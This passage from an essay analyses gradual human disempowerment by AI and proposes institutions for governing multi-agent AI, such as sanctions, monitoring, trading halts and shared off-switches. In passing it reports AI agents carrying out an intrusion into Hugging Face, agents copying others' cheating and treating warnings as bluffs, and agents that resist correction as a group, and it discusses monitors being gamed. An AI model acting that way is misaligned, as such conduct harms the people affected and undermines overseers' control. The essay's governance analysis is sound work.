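2. AI reduces that need.
3. Competition rewards institutions that replace people.
4. People therefore lose influence, even if no AI seeks power, and may be unable to get it back.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because those states needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He says countries that educated people and gave them political power had stronger armies and more productive economies.

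One objection is that people's rights no longer depend on their usefulness. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, predicts that AI will become increasingly important to the economy but that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Defenders of the argument answer that people can keep formal power after losing real control. For example, British officials still act in the King's name, although he decides very little.

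That example also counts against them, because English kings lost their power through open conflict rather than quiet drift. Parliament fought a civil war against one king and executed him, and another lost his throne in 1688. Norway is also a difficulty, because it was already a stable democracy when oil made its government less reliant on ordinary taxpayers, and it remained one. The first step is still plausible, since it requires only that being needed was part of the reason. But protections that people won when they were needed may last for some time afterwards.

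The second step is easiest to see in the economy. Suppose a country's yearly income is 100, with 60 going to workers as wages and 40 to owners of property and companies. AI then does all the work and doubles the total to 200, all of which goes to owners. A 30% tax would raise 60, enough to pay the former workers what they earned before, but they could no longer put pressure on an employer or a government by refusing to work.

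The researcher Tom Davidson makes the strongest case against this step in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that humans as a whole would stay rich, because even if their wages disappeared, they would still own assets and AI could invest for them. Governments could also tax any wages AI systems earned at more than 50%. Defenders of the step reply that everyone would then depend on the state to protect property and collect taxes, just when the state had less need of them. People who lose their savings today can still earn a wage, but in that situation they couldn't. Davidson accepts that economic power would become much more concentrated, and denies only that all humans would lose it.

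Competition, the third step, could push even reluctant institutions along. A bookkeeping firm that pays people to review every decision has higher costs than one that doesn't. If it loses 10% of its customers to cheaper rivals each year, it will have about a third left after ten years. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI. If these teams win because they are efficient, but their human members defer to the AI on questions of value, important work could drift away from what people want even while people still do some of it.

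Davidson doubts that this pressure is strong enough, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and governments can regulate companies. The leaders of these countries and companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them and a strong personal interest in staying in charge. Defenders of the argument reply that the leaders would still have to agree on how to share the gains from restraint, and that some might accept a deal that kept them powerful for life and then handed control to AI.

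Ordinary people may resist as well. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would slow it down. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies have conflicts and organised movements. People also respond to what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of AI could similarly change politics before AI has replaced many people. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed or lead to a better outcome.

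Kulveit and colleagues argue that in the fourth step, losses in the economy, culture and politics could reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could pay for media that make it seem natural to hand decisions to AI, and voters who accept that view would elect governments that allow more of it. Davidson replies that human customers would still choose which culture to pay for. But culture also shapes what customers want, so their choices are a weaker safeguard than they seem.

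Much of the disagreement about this step comes from different meanings of "aligned". Davidson thinks that the convincing versions of the argument depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans in power. He guesses that a disaster in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either of those. This seems right if "aligned" means that an AI looks after people's real interests. But the word can also mean that an AI does what its operator wants. A tax office's AI that is aligned in this second sense might serve the office's interest in avoiding appeals by making it harder for citizens to challenge a bill.

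Handing decisions over to AI need not be a loss, as Davidson also argues. People can be selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might carry out their wishes better than they could. For steering, it matters whether people could take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

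Davidson thinks people could respond when trouble appeared, since a gradual problem would give them time to understand it and they would have powerful AI to help. But the growing bookkeeping firm shows the difficulty with waiting. By the time its owner had clear evidence of a problem, stopping would have cost far more.

Even after these objections, there is a good case that most people could lose influence to a small group of owners and officials. The case that everyone would lose influence is much weaker, because the people with the most power and the best information would have to let it happen to them. Both cases rest mainly on reasoning and historical comparison. Nobody has yet measured whether institutions that use more AI become less responsive to the people they serve.

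### Processes without a culprit

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a related danger in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*. A robust agent-agnostic process continues in much the same way whichever agents carry it out. For example, if the city replaced all 4,000 of Braess's drivers with other people, the morning drive would still take 80 minutes.

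In Critch's main example, companies automate their management one after another. Those that keep human managers are slower and lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until people can no longer follow what the companies are making or why. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live. Every step looks like ordinary business, and a manager who refuses to take part doesn't stop the process, because someone else will take their place.

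Critch and Kulveit's group both describe competition that nobody controls. Kulveit's group explains why people would lose their bargaining power, while Critch explains why removing a particular company or AI system might change nothing. A regulator who looks for a culprit may therefore intervene in the wrong place. Neither argument requires people and AI to become an organism, although Rainey's account of subordinate humans does.

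The weakness of Critch's idea is that almost any trend can look unstoppable in hindsight. To show that a process is agent-agnostic, someone has to identify what draws in replacements for members who leave. On Braess's roads, it is the time a driver saves by taking the link. Among companies, it would be customers moving to cheaper rivals, and a law that bound every company could remove those rivals' advantage. A process may therefore continue through any change of members but stop when the rules change.

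Joseph Bak-Coleman and 16 colleagues were more concerned with how little anyone understands such systems. In *Stewardship of Global Collective Behavior* (2021), they argued that digital networks had changed human groups by connecting far more people, speeding up the spread of information, and letting algorithms decide what people see. Over millions of years, natural selection shaped how honeybee swarms choose a home, but no comparable process has shaped social media. The researchers therefore saw no reason to expect good results from leaving these networks alone.

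"Stewardship of Global Collective Behavior" called for the study of collective behaviour to become a crisis discipline, like conservation biology. Researchers in such fields give advice before they fully understand the problem, because a species may die out while a biologist waits for a complete theory of its ecosystem. This contradicts Davidson's advice to wait until the problem is clearer. Early intervention may also do harm. When day-care centres in Haifa fined parents for picking up their children late, more parents came late. An early mistake is easier to undo, though, if whoever made it can see the result and is still able to stop.

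## Ways to keep such systems steerable

An incentive isn't enough on its own, because someone has to watch the results and stop mistakes. A fine for catching too many fish works only if someone weighs the catch, collects the fine, hears complaints that the scales were wrong, and lowers the limit when fish become scarce. An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and sanctions that assigns this work.

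Bariach and Law give the example of a hundred fishing boats that hear over the radio that whales are nearby. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and come home with a catch. If nobody penalises the ten, fewer captains are likely to turn back next time. Bariach and Law expect well-behaved AI agents to lose out to others in the same way.

Honeybee workers police one another without an institution because each worker gains by destroying a rival's egg. But a captain who reports ten other captains gains little and may make enemies, so people usually have to make monitoring someone's job.

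### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed shared resources themselves. *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares those that sustained a fishery, pasture or water supply with those that failed. One success was the irrigated land around Valencia in Spain. Farmers there take water in turn, so the next in line has a reason to notice when someone takes too long, and guards patrol the canals. On Thursdays, the canals' elected heads hold a court outside the cathedral to hear disputes and impose fines.

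Ostrom drew eight principles from such cases, which Technology and Society's *Technology for Collective Action* (2017) lists. The last column below applies them to computing time that the bookkeeping firm's sixty AI agents might share:

| Principle | What it requires | For the firm's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | It is clear who belongs and what they share | Only registered agents may ask for time |
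| Fit | Rules suit local conditions | Shares shrink when the pool is low |
| Participation | People affected by the rules help to choose them | Members vote on how to divide the pool |
| Monitoring | Members, or monitors they appoint, check compliance | A monitor compares grants with actual use |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties match the seriousness of the offence | A warning, then a day's suspension, then exclusion |
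| Conflict resolution | Disputes end quickly and cheaply | One of the firm's four people hears appeals |
| Autonomy | No outside authority overrules the members' rules | The model's supplier doesn't interfere |
| Nesting | Small groups combine into larger ones | Each team divides its own share |

The field evidence for the principles is good. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) reports that successful irrigation systems in several parts of the world support them, and that researchers have also studied them in forests, fisheries and rangelands. In 2010, Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found the principles well supported. However, this evidence comes mostly from observing existing communities. People who already trust one another may find it easier both to agree on good rules and to limit their catch, so the studies can't fully separate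 the effect of the rules from that of trust.

Technology and Society adds that the principles suit small, local, physical resources best and may not scale to global problems such as carbon emissions. The principles also describe what makes a group last, not whether it benefits anyone outside it. A price cartel with a fixed membership, monitors, graduated penalties and a way to settle disputes would satisfy most of them while overcharging its customers.

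### Rules that software can follow

Jeremy Pitt, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, wanted programs to run institutions of this kind. In 2012, Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis translated six of the eight principles into the event calculus, a form of logic for working out what is true now from a record of past events.

Their rules depend on an idea that Ostrom's analysis had left out, institutionalised power. Anyone in a courtroom can say "guilty", but only the judge or jury can convict by saying it. A simplified rule for the firm's computing time might read:

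*A grant of time to agent* b *is valid if the current allocator makes it,* b *is a member,* b *has asked for time, and* b *has fewer than three offences on record.*

If any other agent sends the same message, nothing happens. The members can also vote to replace the allocator, or to change three offences to two, without rewriting the agents.

Pitt and colleagues tested the rules in simulations of agents that drew on a common pool. The principles helped institutions last and keep their members. Monitoring used resources, so how much of it was worthwhile depended on how the members tended to behave. The result shows that Ostrom's principles can work as code. But the agents were simple programs written for the purpose, so the result is only weak evidence about whether today's language models would obey the principles.

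Software also needs an exact definition of fairness, which a village can often leave vague. Suppose the pool holds 60 hours and two agents ask for 20 and 60. Dividing the hours in proportion to the requests gives 15 and 45. Dividing them equally, then passing the first agent's 10 spare hours to the second, gives 20 and 40. Someone has to choose between these rules before the program can run.

Getting people to start contributing and monitoring is a further problem. *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (Anagnou, Salge and Lewis, 2025) models a group of 20 in which each member gives up 1 to contribute and another 0.5 to monitor. Each monitor makes five checks, and a free-rider loses 1 when caught, so every monitor adds 0.25 to the free-rider's expected loss. Free-riding is still the better choice with three monitors, when that loss is 0.75, but contributing is better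 with five, when it is 1.25. The first person to contribute and monitor, however, would give up 1.5 and get back only 0.24.

The group needs fewer founding members if people misjudge the risk of punishment, even when as many underestimate it as overestimate it. A company that runs its own agents can start the group more easily by appointing the first five monitors.

### Inspection, innovation, intervention

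Pitt also belonged to the working group on systems with people in them at the 2014 Dagstuhl seminar. Hillston and colleagues report that the group proposed a cycle for steering such systems. Engineers inspect what the system is doing, then devise an improvement. They try it in a "mirror world", a test version that reflects real data and behaviour but can't hurt real people. If it works there, they make the change in the real system and inspect it again.

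The group sorted interventions into three types, all of which apply to Braess's roads. A city could change the structure by closing the link between A and B, which would cut the drive from 80 minutes back to 65. It could change the rules by charging a toll. Or it could change what drivers perceive, for instance by asking navigation apps not to show the link.

The toll is the most precise of these. The average trip is close to its shortest when 500 of the 4,000 drivers use the link. The link is then 22.5 minutes quicker than the old routes, so a toll that drivers dislike as much as a 22.5-minute delay would keep the number of users at 500. A simulation could find the 22.5 minutes, but only the next inspection could show how much real drivers will pay to save that time.

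The mirror world is the weakest part of the scheme because it has to simulate people. The AI Economist's learned taxes lost their 16% advantage when real people played. Trials on a small part of the real system are a better test, but the Dagstuhl group did not settle how to run controlled experiments with public policies without breaching research ethics.

The group's own example of a successful intervention was ROSE, a Polish project begun in 2004 to help teachers keep up with the internet. A university in Warsaw trained teachers in workshops and picked natural leaders from each workshop. The leaders taught their colleagues, schools began to prepare courses for one another, and the university's role shrank. The model is attractive because the network could go on adapting with less direction from its founders. But Hillston and colleagues don't compare these schools with any outside the project,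 so it is hard to know how much the arrangement contributed.

### Institutions for AI agents

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that institutions for AI agents must meet three separate requirements: members must cooperate, the group must reach reliable judgments, and people with legitimate authority must decide the group's purpose.

A group can meet one of these requirements and fail another. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. The agents cooperated very effectively, but towards a goal that no authorised person had chosen.

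The requirements can also conflict. If three reviewers confer before judging and two adopt the third's view, they agree more and work together more smoothly, but their verdict is no more reliable than the third reviewer's alone. Strong leaders cause a similar problem, since an editor who can settle every dispute can also silence critics.

Törnberg sets out seven principles for handling these conflicts and applies them to a scientific journal run by AI agents:

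- **Reciprocal contribution.** Operators earn credits by reviewing and spend them to submit papers.
- **Accountable authority.** Editors keep their position by performing well, and authors can appeal to someone independent.
- **Separate functions.** One process decides whether a finding is sound, and another decides how much attention it deserves.
- **Independent views.** Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record a verdict before seeing anyone else's.
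- **Criticism and correction.** Agents earn rewards for replicating and challenging published work.
- **Human direction.** People set the research goals, and agents choose the methods.
- **Adaptation.** People revise the rules when agents respond to them in unexpected ways.

Under the first principle, if every paper needs three reviews, a submission should cost three credits and a review should earn one, so that reviewing keeps pace with writing. But operators could earn credits with careless reviews or trade favourable ones, so Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews.

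Törnberg runs such a journal, MoltJournal, which puts five of the principles into practice. The paper reports no results from the journal, but it proposes experiments in which matched groups of agents work under different rules. These experiments would give much cleaner evidence than Ostrom could get from villages.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), suggests that general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents that trade with one another. It proposes four layers of defence: rules for the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and outside regulation.

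The four layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If each misses one attack in ten, independently of the others, all four miss one in 10,000. If the same attacks get past every layer, perhaps because one model does all the monitoring, the four together could still miss one in ten. Tomašev and colleagues say the design depends on failures being largely unrelated, but they don't measure whether the failures would be.

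An earlier DeepMind paper, *Virtual Agent Economies*, treats the boundary between the agents' economy and the human one as the main thing to control. If agents traded in their own currency, a crash in their economy would be less likely to spread to people's savings. But a completely sealed market would be useless, since agents are valuable only if they can affect the outside world. No single company can decide how open the boundary is, because that depends on what all the companies do.

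Törnberg agrees with Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind on much, including the need for records of what agents do and for a human or company that answers for each one. They disagree more about secrecy. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring from the agents so that they can't game it, while Törnberg wants decisions and the reasons for them on record so that others can contest them. Both have a point, and a workable compromise would be to publish the rules and the reasons for each penalty but keep secret which transactions the monitors will check.

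### What each measure secures and costs

| Measure | What it secures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and liability | Someone who answers for the harm | Privacy, and a barrier to small operators |
| Limits on speed and scale | Time to notice a problem | Slower useful work |
| Trading halts | A break in a chain reaction | Lost trade, and panic before the halt |
| Sanctions | A reason to obey | Pay for monitors, and some wrongful penalties |
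| Diversity of models | Mistakes that differ | Weaker members and harder coordination |
| Human authority over goals | Purposes that people have chosen | Time, and slower decisions |

The evidence on these measures is uneven, partly because the subject is new. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind says in a 2026 article excerpted on The Living Library that "there just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet".

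To identify agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each one an unforgeable code tied to a verified legal owner, including agents that other agents create. This would make it harder to return under a new name, as banned contributors to curl did. Neither they nor Törnberg test the proposal. The code also wouldn't show which of many linked agents caused a harm, so Tomašev and colleagues want a tamper-proof log as well. Liability has another drawback, because safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive. Careful owners will lose business unless customers can recognise a safer agent and will pay extra for it.

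Owners could also put down a deposit that they lose if their agent misbehaves. If cheating brings in $200 and monitors catch one cheat in ten, the deposit has to exceed $2,000 to make cheating unprofitable. For sixty agents, the bookkeeping firm would have to tie up more than $120,000. Catching half of all cheats would lower the required deposit to just over $400 per agent.

A small fee per message would limit speed. At a tenth of a cent each, an agent that sends 50 messages pays five cents and one that sends a million pays $1,000. But an honest agent would also have to pay to warn everyone about a fault. The closest test of slowing agents down is a study by Bichler and colleagues, in which models that revised their prices less often set more competitive prices. Those models also saw less of the price history, so the slower pace may not explain the result.

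Limits on scale can include a cap on how many others each agent reaches. Cheating that spreads when each agent has six neighbours may die out when each has only two. A cheater with two neighbours will convert only 0.67 others on average if it has a one in three chance of converting each. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing the market into compartments with monitored gates between them. These compartments would slow the spread of warnings as well as cheating.

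Trading halts have the longest record. A five-second pause helped end the 2010 flash crash, but China's market-wide halt went much worse in January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Many observers thought that investors rushed to sell before the halt could trap them, and the authorities suspended the rule after four trading days. For agents, Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest graduated steps, from higher fees for a few very active agents to a general pause. They also point out that stopping an agent isn't enough if it has already delegated work to others, so the system must track every delegated task.

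Sanctions have the best direct evidence. In the simulated markets of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, automatic penalties worked where a written ban did not. The shared-pool games with people suggest that exclusions should be temporary, because the learned rule's temporary exclusions kept more players in the game than permanent ones did. The learned rule resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions, although the program was given no information about them.

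The 2025 study of medical diagnoses supports mixing people and models, since doctors and models together did better than either kind alone. Diversity is less effective at keeping markets honest, since some mixed pairs of pricing agents still held prices well above cost. It is also hard to achieve when a few companies supply most of the best models.

People can keep authority over a system's goals without approving its every action, and approving every action soon becomes impossible. If each of the firm's sixty agents made 100 decisions a day and each decision took two minutes to check, the firm would need 25 people to do the checking. Törnberg would have people choose goals and acceptable risks and leave the rest to the agents. This works only if people can still stop the group, and Agrawal and colleagues showed in theory that agents that accept correction individually may resist it as a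 group. An owner should therefore test the off-switch on all sixty agents at once.

### Would machines obey rules made for people?

Törnberg takes this objection seriously. Human institutions rely on people having one lasting identity and a reputation to protect, but an owner can delete an agent with a bad record and start a fresh copy. Agents may also respond to threats differently from people. For instance, some of DeepMind's agents decided that the warning against cheating was a bluff after they saw cheats go unpunished, though a person might well have concluded the same.

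Part of the answer is to penalize the agent's owner, who has a bank account and a legal name and so can't start afresh. The owner can then retrain or replace the agent. Software can also restrict machines more tightly than law restricts people, because it can withhold the permission an action needs, while a law against theft doesn't make stealing impossible. An agent may still find a flaw in the system.

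Machines change faster than people do, which makes it harder to keep rules for them working. Valencia's farmers could keep much the same rules for generations because the farmers themselves stayed much the same. Two versions of Claude Opus, for example, differed sharply in how readily they copied other agents' cheating. A rule that works on one version of an agent may fail on the next, so an institution that governs agents has to repeat its tests whenever a supplier updates the model.

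### Who controls the levers?

A body that can pause every agent in a market could use that power to pause only its rivals' agents. The Dagstuhl group listed this danger among its unsolved problems and asked how such systems could resist takeover by minority interests. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) thinks a single ruler is less likely than a few platforms that each tightly control their own agents, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Someone harmed by a deal between agents on two platforms might find that neither platform accepts responsibility.

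The usual remedy is to divide power. Baronchelli's model is markets, where different institutions hold different powers. The Berkman Klein Center's *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (2026) describes a similar proposal for many overlapping centres of authority. Evans and colleagues would give each branch of government its own AI systems, so that a labour department's system could audit a company's hiring program and a court's system could check the executive branch's risk assessments. But if one supplier built all these systems, they might all miss the problems that the supplier overlooked, and the supplier would have a way to influence all of them.

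Dividing control of an off-switch among several people can reduce the risk of abuse without making the switch harder to use. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of abusing it in a given year and is available in 90% of emergencies. If there are three holders and any two must agree, the chance of abuse falls to 0.7% and the chance of being able to act rises to 97%. This assumes that the holders are independent, which they wouldn't be if the same minister appointed all three.

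Two people can't confer within five seconds, so the first response to a crash has to be automatic or left to one person. Keeping that first pause short reduces the risk of abuse. For example, it could lapse after an hour unless two of the three holders renew it and publish their reasons.
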